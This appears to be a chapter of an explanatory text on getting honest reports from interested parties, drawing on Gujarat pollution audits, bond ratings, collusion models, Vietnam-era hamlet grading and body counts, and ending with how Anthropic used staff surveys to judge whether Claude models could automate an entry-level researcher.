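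In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of plants that were under the old system. The auditors of those plants had no warning, and the measurements did not affect their pay, so these back-checks show what auditors reported when they expected nobody to check.

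### False reports and real pollution

The clearest results are for particulates, the fine soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks.

The auditors also placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. The true readings would have clustered there too if plants had saved money by cleaning the air just enough to pass, or if the Board had set a limit that most plants could barely meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some plants got worse figures than they deserved because an auditor who invents a narrow pass saves the cost of measuring.

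Across all the pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings were false passes. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system removed about 70% of the understatement. Some auditors were still dishonest under the new system, since auditors put 39% of particulate readings just inside the limit, while the back-checks put 14% there.

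In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a plant under the new one. This suggests that the new system didn't simply attract more honest firms. When Duflo and colleagues compared the 15 firms' figures with the back-checks, in a much smaller sample, the estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

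About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

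The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the ones furthest above them. When the Board's inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. More truthful reports seem to have changed the plants' behaviour only where the principal was likely to act on them.

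Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions. In a research summary, they report that the Gujarat government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### Which part of the reform did the work

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got the whole package. To test the changes separately, the researchers would have had to divide 473 plants into many small groups, and the differences between the groups would have been too uncertain to be useful.

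Some parts would also have had little effect alone. If a central pool had paid the auditors but the plants had still chosen them, the plants would have kept choosing lenient ones. Back-checks would have been a weak threat if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought in customers. Auditors assigned to plants but paid the old fee could not have afforded to do the measurements. Auditors paid a higher fee but not back-checked could have skipped the measurements and kept the extra money, or shared it with the plant.

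There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. At plants under that system, the pollution that auditors reported had been drifting down, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to other plants just as pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made reports more truthful, but it wasn't randomly assigned, and something else might have changed that January. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if a college had recently checked one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

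Higher income probably wasn't why firms reported more truthfully, because a firm that worked under both systems had the extra money in either case but was more truthful under only one.

### Bond issuers who pay for their own ratings

The bond market offers a test in which little changed except who paid. A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Agencies used to sell these grades to investors. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's followed in 1974.

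Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds where it could expect larger fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker, which is where a conflict of interest should matter most.

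Comparing Standard & Poor's ratings with Moody's helps rule out a general improvement in bond quality as the reason Standard & Poor's ratings rose, since that should have raised both agencies' ratings. The comparison doesn't prove that the new ratings were wrong, because Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before. But if it was correcting that harshness, it had no particular reason to raise ratings mainly where the fees were high.

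Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that fit this pattern. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found a bigger gap between their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. An agency can therefore have accurate information and still publish a more flattering rating.

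### What the agent would pay for silence

In Gujarat, a plant could reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. On the farm, the manager would have to reward the foreman secretly. Collusion is an agreement between reporter and agent to mislead the principal, and Tirole's 1986 article *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* is the standard analysis of it. A fixed wage keeps the reporter honest only if the agent cannot secretly reward him; otherwise, the principal has to outbid the agent.

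*Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) sets out a simpler version of the model, which Tirole gave in 1992. Suppose the owner wants a field drained, which is worth £1,000 to her. The job costs the manager either £400 or £500, with equal probability, and only he knows which. If she offered £400, he would refuse half the time, so she does better to pay £500 every time, even though she overpays by £100 half the time.

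Now suppose she asks the foreman to look into it. If the job is cheap, he has a 60% chance of finding an invoice that proves it. If the job is expensive, he finds nothing. The manager knows whether the foreman has found an invoice. Because an invoice is hard information, the foreman can cheat only by claiming he found nothing when he did find one.

If the foreman shows the owner the invoice, she pays the manager £400 instead of £500. The manager would therefore pay up to £100 for the foreman's silence. He cannot safely hand over cash, so suppose he offers favours, which the foreman values at 30% less than they cost to provide. A favour that costs the manager £100 is then worth £70 to the foreman. If the owner pays the foreman less than £70 for the invoice, he does better by hiding it. At exactly £70 he is indifferent, so in practice she would pay slightly more.

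She saves £100 on the job and pays £70 for the proof, which leaves her £30 ahead. In 100 such jobs, the foreman would find about 30 invoices, and she would gain £900. If favours lost no value between the manager and the foreman, she would have to pay the full £100 and would gain nothing by employing him. If they lost 80% of their value, she would need to pay only £20 and keep £80. In this model, the foreman is useful to her only because it is difficult for the manager to bribe him.

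Tirole thought most such rewards were favours. Workers can reward their foreman by keeping the shop free of strikes, and defence contractors can hire the civil servants who used to deal with them. Even if the principal notices, she can rarely prove anything, since the contractor can always say it hired the official for his talent. These bargains depend on trust, which takes time to build, so Tirole suggested keeping the relationships short. He pointed to France's senior civil servants, who move between organisations.

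Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation is not enough when the agent chooses the replacement. An auditor that had to leave one plant could still use its reputation for leniency to get hired by another.

The manager might also pay the foreman not to search at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this bargain to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. Suppose the job is cheap, and the foreman would want £12 for the trouble of searching. A search has a 60% chance of costing the manager £100, so he would spend up to £60 on favours to prevent it, and those favours would be worth £42 to the foreman. A £70 reward for evidence would also bring the foreman £42 on average, but he would have to search to get it. To match the bribe and cover the £12, the owner has to raise the reward to £90. She should therefore pay noticeably more for a report with evidence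 than for one without, unless searching is easy.

### When the reporter can invent the evidence

A reward for exposure is dangerous if the foreman doesn't have to prove anything. Suppose the owner takes his word that a job is cheap, offers the manager £400, and pays the foreman £70 once the field is drained. The foreman then has a reason to call every job cheap. If the job really costs £500, the manager refuses it and the foreman loses nothing. In 100 jobs he would collect his reward 50 times instead of 30.

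The owner would end up with 50 undrained fields. After paying the manager and the foreman, she would gain £26,500 from the other 50, compared with £50,000 if she had never employed the foreman and paid the manager £500 every time. She would also have accused the manager of overcharging on 50 jobs where he had quoted an honest price.

An owner who expected this would ignore the foreman. In Tirole's example, an engineer inspects a worker's parts and can falsify what he finds, so secret payments make him useless. Baliga replied that soft information can be as valuable as hard information if the principal questions the reporter and the agent separately. The owner asks the foreman and the agent at the same time whether the foreman knows that the job is cheap, and pays as follows once the field is drained.

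| Foreman's answer | Manager's answer | Manager receives | Foreman receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | £400 | £70 |
| No | No | £500 | Nothing |
| Different from the manager's | Different from the foreman's | Nothing | Nothing |

If each expects the other to tell the truth, neither gains by lying alone, because their answers would differ. They can't both gain by agreeing to lie together either. When the foreman knows that the job is cheap, both could answer "no", and the manager would receive an extra £100. But even if he spent all of it on favours for the foreman, they would be worth only £70 to the foreman, who gets that much for telling the truth. When the foreman doesn't know, both could answer "yes" so that the foreman collects £70, but that wouldn't cover the £100 the manager would lose. The owner gains the same £900 over 100 jobs as she did with invoices.

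The employer must not profit when the two reporters disagree, or she could bribe one to contradict the other and so avoid paying what she owes. Baliga would make her forfeit a large sum whenever their answers differ. Few employers seem likely to sign such a contract.

The scheme also has a gap. When the foreman doesn't know the cost, he gets nothing whether he answers honestly or not. He could threaten to answer "yes" unless the manager did him a favour, since carrying out the threat would cost the manager his £500 and the foreman nothing. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, note that Baliga did not consider a supervisor who acts on his own like this. They distinguish such extortion from collusion by who suffers. In collusion, a lazy manager has to bribe the foreman and so loses some of what he gained by being lazy, whereas in extortion, a hard-working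 manager has to pay for an honest report and so loses some of his reason to work hard.

Angelucci and Russo assume that supervisors will take any such opportunity. They find that soft reports are worthless if the foreman and manager can bargain only after the work is over. If the owner appoints the foreman before the work starts, and rewards both men when she can see for herself that it succeeded, the foreman has a reason to promise the manager a fair report, because the promise encourages the manager to work. This depends on the foreman keeping his word. With hard information, it makes no difference when the owner appoints the foreman.

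The foreman's present share of a bonus caused trouble because it depends on the owner's opinion, which his letters can change. The reward in Angelucci and Russo's model depends partly on a result he cannot alter, such as the merchant's payment for the crop. They also find that the owner should not let the foreman set the manager's pay, since he would then send whichever report brought in the most money.

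None of these schemes suits an owner with one foreman and a few jobs a year. She can protect the manager more simply by rewarding only evidence she can verify and by hearing his side before acting on an accusation.

### The choices in order

The principal first has to decide who selects the reporter. In every existing audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. The principal can instead choose the reporter herself or, if there are several candidates, pick one at random. But knowledge is lost each time the reporter changes. An accountant may need months to learn a company's books, so the principal may want to assign auditors for several years at a time. At a minimum, the farm's owner should not let the manager hire the foreman.

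The reporter's fee should come from the principal or a common fund, stay the same whatever the verdict, and be large enough to cover the work. In Gujarat, the fee was 45,000 rupees for an audit that plants had been buying for 24,000. Research money paid for the common fund there. A permanent scheme could fund the audits by charging every plant the same levy, so that no plant paid its own auditor.

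Somebody also has to be able to dismiss a bad reporter. If the agent can do it, the reporter will fear giving an unfavorable verdict. This is true of both pollution auditors and outside evaluators of AI models. If only the principal can do it, the reporter may start telling her what she wants to hear. She can reduce that danger by dismissing reporters for inaccuracy and not for unwelcome news, but without independent measurements she can't tell which reports are inaccurate and may keep a careless reporter.

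The last choice is who repeats the reporter's measurements. This back-checker should have no stake in the verdict, use the same method as the reporter, and arrive unannounced before conditions have changed much. Checking everything would mean paying for the work twice, but a sample can be enough. Suppose the reporter is an auditor who falsifies one reading at each of ten plants. If each reading has a one in five chance of being back-checked, there is about an 11% chance that none of them is. The penalty for being caught must still exceed what the auditor gained by cheating.

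Back-checkers can be corrupted too. Duflo and colleagues measured the effects over two years and warn that they might weaken if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They mention a proposal by Rahman (2012) that would help, in which the principal secretly changes something herself and checks whether the reporter notices. For example, the owner could have a neighbour add ten sacks to the barn, then see whether the foreman's next count includes them.

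She should suspect that the arrangements have failed if reports cost less than the work they describe, or if back-checks nearly always differ from the reports in the same direction. She should also be suspicious if figures are accurate only where the reporter expects a check, or if they bunch just inside a limit. A careful manager may really keep costs just under a limit, though, so she needs a second measurement before she accuses anyone. For example, if the foreman has to tell her about any loss above £500, and the farm's accounts show a dozen losses between £480 and £500 but none between £500 and £520, she should have someone else value the next few losses.

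## Combining reports and checking them against outside evidence

If an owner has one letter praising the manager, the value of a second opinion depends on why the two writers might agree. The bookkeeper's agreement with the foreman adds nothing if the bonus they share would lead her to praise any manager, but the owner seldom knows whether it would.

### Why unanimous praise can mean so little

Suppose there is an even chance that the bonus makes everyone on the farm praise the manager, whatever they have seen. Otherwise it influences nobody, and each person independently praises a good manager 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The owner cannot tell which is the case.

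If *n* people write to her, a good manager can get unanimous praise in two ways. Either the bonus is at work, with probability ½, or it isn't and all *n* people praise him independently, with probability ½ × 0.9ⁿ. The same is true of a bad manager, with 0.2 in place of 0.9. The likelihood ratio of unanimous praise is therefore

(½ + ½ × 0.9ⁿ) / (½ + ½ × 0.2ⁿ) = (1 + 0.9ⁿ) / (1 + 0.2ⁿ).

The table compares this with a case where each person independently has a 50% chance of giving in to the bonus, and with a case where nobody has a bonus.

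| Favourable letters | Shared incentive | Separate incentives | No incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 410 |
| 16 | 1.2 | about 1,600 | about 28 billion |

When the letter writers share an incentive, a second favourable letter helps slightly, because two independent people would seldom both praise a bad manager by mistake. Sixteen favourable letters are worth less than one, because sixteen independent people would all praise even a good manager only 19% of the time. Such complete agreement is mostly evidence that the bonus influenced the writers. If the owner began with even odds, two favourable letters would raise her confidence that the manager is good to about 63%, but sixteen would raise it to only 54%.

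If the probability of a shared incentive is *s*, the likelihood ratio of unanimous praise cannot exceed 1/*s*. Here the limit is 2. If the probability were one in ten, the limit would be 10, and the highest ratio the owner could get would be about 7, from three letters. She would learn more by finding out whether the incentive is at work than by collecting more letters.

A little disagreement can even help the manager, but only if the incentive affects everybody or nobody. In that case, if two people praise him and one criticises him, the criticism shows that the bonus swayed nobody, so the owner can treat all three letters as independent. Their combined likelihood ratio is 4.5 × 4.5 × (0.1/0.8), or about 2.5, compared with 1.7 for three favourable letters. If the critic wants the manager's job, however, the criticism doesn't show why the others praised him.

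### Reporters who want opposite verdicts

A second reporter is more useful if she has something to gain by exposing the first one's exaggerations. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn and cannot verify what either tells her. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it does help if they are biased in opposite directions, unless both are extremists.

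Suppose the manager's year deserves 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the foreman wants a rating 0.1 too high. If the bookkeeper wants the same, she will confirm his claim of 0.6. Suppose the owner instead consults a rival of the manager, who wants a rating 0.1 too low. The owner shows him the foreman's figure and lets him propose a lower one, but ignores any proposal that would benefit him even if the foreman's figure were correct.

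If the foreman's claim of 0.6 were true, the rival would want a rating of 0.5 and would prefer anything between 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.6. The owner therefore ignores the rival's proposals in that range, but accepts 0.4, because the rival would gain nothing from it if the foreman were right. The truth is 0.5, so the rival wants exactly 0.4 and proposes it. The foreman would have done better to claim 0.5. The rival would then have had to propose 0.3 to be believed, which is no closer to the 0.4 he wants than 0.5 is, so he would have let the claim stand.

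This threat fails in very bad years. If the true quality is 0.05, the foreman can safely claim 0.15, because the rival would have to propose a rating below zero to be believed. Krishna and Morgan found that a longer debate, in which the experts can reply to each other, may reveal the whole truth.

The experts in the paper's model know everything, so they make no honest mistakes for a second reporter to correct. A second reporter with the same bias is therefore useless in that model, though one helps slightly in the table above.

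When reporters have to search for evidence, opposed interests have another advantage. *Advocates* (1999), by Tirole and fellow economist Mathias Dewatripont, explains why it can be better to hire two partisans than one neutral investigator. Suppose the owner will raise the manager's pay if she sees evidence only in his favour, and dismiss him if she sees evidence only against him. If she sees both kinds or neither, she will change nothing. She cannot see how hard an investigator works, so she can base the investigator's pay only on what she decides.

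If the owner pays one investigator whenever she raises the manager's pay or dismisses him, the investigator will stop after finding evidence for one side, or hide whatever he finds for the other, because evidence for both sides would cancel out and she would change nothing. If she pays him when she changes nothing, he can earn his fee without searching. But if she pays one investigator when she raises the manager's pay and another when she dismisses the manager, each has a reason to search. Each also has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, so the owner depends on the opponent to find it.

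When one side has far more resources, its critic's failure to find a fault is stronger evidence that there is none. Suppose the manager's critic would find a serious fault 90% of the time if he had a month and an accountant, but only 20% of the time if he had an afternoon. If the owner thinks there is an even chance of such a fault, the critic's failure to find one should lower that to about 9% in the first case, but only to about 44% in the second. An owner who treats the two failures alike will favour whichever side can afford more investigation.

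Opposed reporters also fail to expose a fact that both want to hide. The manager of the next estate may gladly report a poor harvest on this one but keep quiet about the water that both estates take illegally from the river. The owner may hear the two managers argue about everything else and conclude that they are hiding nothing. Similarly, rivals for promotion in a large organisation may both want their superiors to believe that the whole enterprise is succeeding.

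### Grading hamlets in Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, the United States supported the government of South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, who were communist insurgents, and North Vietnamese forces. Neither side's progress was easy to see on a map. Moïse writes in *The War in Numbers* that the Americans were perhaps bound to rely heavily on statistics, and that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was especially eager for them.

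In January 1967 the United States began the Hamlet Evaluation System. Every month, the American adviser in each district assessed every hamlet in it on standard criteria for security, government, health, education and the local economy. Grades ran from A (best) to E (worst), with a separate category, VC, for hamlets the insurgents controlled. Grades A to C meant reasonably secure government control. The advisers were also working to secure the districts they graded.

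Moïse identifies two upward biases. American and Vietnamese officers whose careers benefited from apparent progress often influenced the grades. The government might also fail to recognise a place under complete insurgent control as a hamlet, so nobody would count it.

| Date | Hamlets with grades | Graded A to C |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 11,830 | 40% |
| January 1968 | 11,846 | 45% |
| May 1968 | 11,563 | 40% |
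| January 1969 | 11,347 | 60% |
| January 1970 | 11,340 | 81% |

Whatever their stakes, the advisers did report a setback. The share in the top three grades fell between January and May 1968, when the communists launched the Tet Offensive and took more territory.

The gains are less certain than they look, because the percentages leave out hamlets without a grade. Counting all 1,668 ungraded hamlets in January 1969 as insecure would lower the share graded A to C from 60% to 53%. The figures also depend on whether they measure hamlets or population. In January 1967, the hamlets graded A to C were 40% of all hamlets but held 55% of the population, so an official who wanted to sound optimistic could report the share of population.

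#### Body counts

American commanders in Vietnam also judged their units by the body count, the number of enemy dead each unit reported. Moïse writes that a low count could hurt an officer's chances of promotion. Some officers counted civilians killed in the crossfire, and others invented figures. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion there, recalled that superiors would radio him for a count after a battle. If he had none, they told him to make one up, and he might answer 250.

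Douglas Kinnard, a general in Vietnam who later became a political scientist, overheard a superior press for higher counts without asking for a false report. According to *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), a colonel said the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, and his general replied that brigade commanders were not, implying that the colonel could be replaced.

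For *The War Managers*, Douglas Kinnard sent a questionnaire in 1974 to 173 army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and guaranteed them anonymity. More than two-thirds replied. He later told *The Washington Post* that 61% thought the body count was grossly exaggerated. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* gives the wording as "often inflated". One general wrote that many commanders filed false reports to avoid losing their commands.

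By 1974 the generals had less to gain from a high count, and the admission embarrassed their own army, so their answers are more credible than the original reports. But a general could blame his subordinates without admitting that he had pressed them for higher numbers. The survey is therefore better evidence that the figures were false than of who was responsible.

The total may still have been roughly right. Moïse argues that uncounted deaths from bombing, shelling and disease at least roughly balanced the invented ones. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks estimates that American body counts were off by no more than 15% or 20% overall.

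A roughly correct total does not make the individual reports useful. Suppose two battalions each kill 50 soldiers, and artillery kills 200 more whom nobody counts. One battalion reports 50 and the other 250. The reported total of 300 is correct, but a general who uses the reports to decide promotions will reward the officer who lied.

### Testing the advisers' grades

In 1967 an army evaluation unit hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company, to test the hamlet grades. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) describes how American teams interviewed the advisers in 40 districts, promising them anonymity. In 28 of those districts, students from Saigon University separately questioned 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The two groups did not appear to local people to be working on the same study.

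Analysts converted the villagers' answers into one set of grades and the hamlet chiefs' answers into another. They made a third set of their own by choosing between the villagers' and chiefs' answers. The table shows how closely the advisers' grades correlated with each set, where 1 means perfect correlation and 0 means none.

| Advisers compared with | Security | Development | All grades |
|---|---|---|---|
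| Hamlet chiefs | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Analysts | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Villagers | Too little information | Too little information | 0.07 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was basically sound for the whole country and for districts, and reasonably reliable for trends in security. The advisers were no more optimistic about security than the other sources, and perhaps slightly less. Their average grade was within one letter of the analysts' average in 20 of the 28 districts, too optimistic in seven, and too pessimistic in one.

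The villagers' answers gave less support to the advisers' grades. The advisers' overall grades were within one letter of the villagers' in 69% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67%. The villagers' answers were also an imperfect standard, because the villagers might have been afraid to speak frankly to strangers and their interviews covered only 16 of the system's 35 topics.

The advisers' agreement with the hamlet chiefs is weaker evidence than it first appears, because some advisers may have been repeating what the chiefs told them. 45% of the advisers named village or hamlet chiefs among their sources, and the chiefs were officials of the government whose control the advisers were grading. The analysts' grades have the same problem, because they were also based partly on the chiefs' answers.

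Pool and colleagues also found no sign that advisers inflated their grades to advance their careers, but this finding relied partly on the advisers' own word. Only one of the 40 admitted that his superior's likely reaction affected his grades. The researchers also tracked each adviser's grades over time and found mostly small increases, but acknowledged that advisers might still be failing to report declines.

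Some of the optimism probably came from ignorance. By the analysts' standard, six of the 12 advisers who spoke no Vietnamese were more than a letter grade too optimistic, compared with one of the 16 who spoke some. These are small numbers. A penalty for inflated grades would not have helped an adviser who couldn't talk to the villagers.

The study's largest gap was that, for safety reasons, its interviewers visited no hamlets graded E or VC, which had made up 40% of the total in January 1967. Its findings therefore cannot show how accurate the grades were where the government was weakest.

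### Asking for facts and computing the grade

The original system required each adviser to both observe a hamlet and grade it. Grading caused problems even when advisers had no wish to mislead. According to Pool and colleagues, some advisers gave a hamlet an E for medical services if no mobile medical team visited it, even if a good government clinic was nearby. The full instructions allowed a higher grade, but those advisers had read only the worksheet. About half the advisers changed some of their predecessor's grades in their first month, and headquarters could not tell whether the hamlets had changed or only the advisers' opinions of them.

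A 1970 revision separated the two tasks. Advisers answered factual questions, and a central computer program calculated the grade. The *Data Appendix* to a later economic study lists some of the questions, such as what share of households had access to motor vehicles, and whether any of the village's farmland was uncultivated and, if so, whether poor security was the main reason. The list of programs in *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)* includes "Bayesian Score", named after the rule for updating odds that the owner applied to the foreman's letter.

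A simplified example shows how such a program can turn answers into a grade. Suppose that officials sleep in 90% of secure hamlets and 30% of insecure ones, that the school is open in 80% and 40%, and that farmers have abandoned land in 10% and 50%. The likelihood ratios for a yes answer are then 3, 2 and 1/5. If an adviser answers yes to all three questions about a hamlet, the program multiplies the ratios to get 1.2, which raises the probability that the hamlet is secure from 50% to about 55%. An adviser grading the hamlet directly might have given it a B out of pride in the school.

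Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among hamlets of the same kind, one answer does not make another more likely. If the school stays open mainly because officials live nearby, the first two facts are partly the same evidence, and the program will assign too high a probability to its conclusion. The adviser can still lie, but another visitor can check whether the school is open more easily than whether the hamlet deserves a B. Lying is also less useful to an adviser who does not know how much each answer counts.

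The revision did not satisfy everyone. According to Hunt's *New Directions*, the Nixon White House considered the system's findings vague and ambiguous, and knew that people doubted claims based on its scores. Feichtinger's *Computing Counterinsurgency* (2022) notes that the system was already highly controversial during the war. Connable's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) argues more broadly against centralised, quantitative assessment in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and recommends assessments that keep the local context.

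Connable has a point, because a fixed list of questions can miss what matters most in a particular village. But a local adviser's interests can influence the verdict more when he writes his own account. Headquarters can ask for both, as long as it computes the grade from the facts first and records its reasons for any change it then makes because of the account.

Some later evidence supports the system. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, used its data to test theories about attacks on civilians in civil wars. As those theories predict, the killing of civilians depended on how much control each side had in an area. Random or wholly invented grades would probably not have produced this pattern. But the pattern would have survived if every adviser had raised his grades by the same amount, so it supports comparisons between hamlets more than claims about how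 many were secure. Moïse also thinks the grades were probably more realistic than the body counts or the military's estimates of enemy strength.

### How to combine the reports

The farm's owner can copy the useful part of the 1970 revision by asking the foreman how many lambs died and when he drained each field, then judging his answers by a rule she wrote down before she saw them. If he corrects an earlier answer, he should say whether the farm has changed or only his information has. Pool and colleagues proposed a similar practice for Vietnam, where an asterisk would mark any grade that an adviser had changed because his view of the hamlet was different.

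The owner should also collect each person's report before the reporters confer. If two neutral reporters praise the manager independently, their reports have a combined likelihood ratio of about 20. If the second copies the first, the ratio remains 4.5, even though the two letters look the same in both cases. Once the owner has both letters, she can let the writers question each other, since people with opposed interests may expose each other's errors.

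American intelligence agencies did much of their arguing about enemy strength in Vietnam before they settled on a figure. In 1967 the military command there put it at about 297,000, while evidence presented at interagency conferences pointed to well over 400,000. Moïse writes that military analysts, under pressure from their commanders, presented figures they believed were too low. In October the command dropped local militias and political workers from the total, which fell to about 236,000.

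The Central Intelligence Agency had less reason than the military to make the campaign look successful. *Why CIA Analysts Were Doubtful About Vietnam* (2024) says that the CIA's finished reports generally stayed pessimistic, although its senior officers and coordination with other agencies muted some of its analysts' doubts. It also says that the analysts sometimes made serious mistakes. A president who received each agency's first estimate separately would at least have seen how much the estimates differed.

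Predictions can show later whether a reporter deserved to be believed. The owner can ask the foreman for the probability that the harvest will exceed 400 sacks, and score him by the squared difference between his answer and the result, counting 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If he believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, his expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

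This expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so he does best by reporting what he believes. If he believes the chance is 60%, reporting 60% gives him an expected score of 0.24, while reporting 90% gives 0.33. His share of the manager's bonus could still outweigh a bad score, so the score has to affect his pay or his future as a reporter. The result must also come from someone else, such as the merchant.

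One wrong prediction proves little. But if the foreman gives 20 separate predictions a 90% chance and only 12 come true, he is almost certainly overconfident or exaggerating, because someone whose probabilities were accurate would do that badly less than once in 2,000 times. An adviser in Vietnam could have given the probability that insurgents would attack each hamlet in the next three months, which would have been much easier to score than a vague statement that security was improving.

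Finally, the owner should examine some of the manager's work herself, or send someone with no stake in the verdict. Unlike a back-check, this can cover things nobody reported. Suppose the farm has 200 sections of fence and she inspects 20 chosen at random. If 15% of the sections were broken, she would have less than a 4% chance of finding all 20 intact. A clean sample makes widespread damage unlikely, though she could easily miss one gap large enough for the sheep to escape through.

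The sample must include places that are hard to reach. If a flooded lane keeps her visitor from inspecting a quarter of the fence, the manager may have neglected that quarter for the same reason. She should record those sections as unknown and work out her verdict twice, once assuming they are all sound and once assuming they are all broken. If the two verdicts differ, she should wait for the lane to dry before she pays the bonus.

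## Judging AI models by surveys of the developer's staff

Before an AI company releases a model, its leaders have to judge what the model can do. They are the principal, the model is the agent, and the employees who have worked with it are the reporters. Leaders can try the model themselves, but they can't watch every task it does for hundreds of engineers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In 2025, one of the policy's capability thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Such a model might speed up AI research so much that the company's methods of assessing risk could not keep up. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals nobody intended, and explain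 how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

### Why test scores were no longer enough

Anthropic used to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold by running automated tests, which gave it short research tasks such as making a piece of code run faster. A model that failed them could not do a researcher's whole job, but passing did not show that it could, because the tasks would take a person hours and the job involves projects that last for weeks.

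Suppose a model above the threshold passes such a test 99% of the time. If models below the threshold pass only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 20. Once models below it pass 95% of the time, the ratio is about 1.04, and a pass is almost no evidence that a model is above the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports its tests of the model and its safety conclusions, records this change. The model scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the threshold out. On another task it made code run 252 times faster, and Anthropic estimates that a person would need about eight hours to achieve a 200-fold speedup. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 427-fold with experimental software around it, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert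 work.

Anthropic considered building longer tests but expected to depend more on expert judgement. The experts closest to hand were its own employees.

### From a survey of heavy users to no survey

Anthropic surveyed 18 members of its technical staff about Opus 4.5, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Each spent over two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic decided in advance that the survey would count towards ruling out the threshold if fewer than half thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. Up to eight people could have said yes to the first question without changing the result. None did, although two called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats.

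The survey mattered more for the next Opus model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the decision rested "primarily" on the answers of 16 employees. Anthropic included people from general research and maintenance roles because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about it. It set no pass mark this time, but expected that a model over the threshold would get many yes answers from most parts of the company.

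Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model with restricted access. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. In a separate survey, staff said on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. This was presumably the Slack poll of 130 people that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, mentions in its own survey research.

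| Model | Staff asked about replacing a researcher | Answers | Reported productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users | None said yes | Median 100%, mean 220% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of roles | 5 said likely or already possible; none did after follow-up, but 1 never answered directly | Median 100%, mean 152% |
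| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 18 | 1 said already possible, 4 gave a 50% chance within three months | About 300% (separate survey) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | No survey reported | None | None reported |

The last column does not show a trend, because the samples differed and the Mythos Preview figure is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary mean does.

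By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had also changed the threshold. To cross it, a model now had to be able to replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. An employee could think the model was as good as a new recruit and still place it below this threshold. Anthropic placed it there mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer formed this view by talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was hard to make clear to outsiders.

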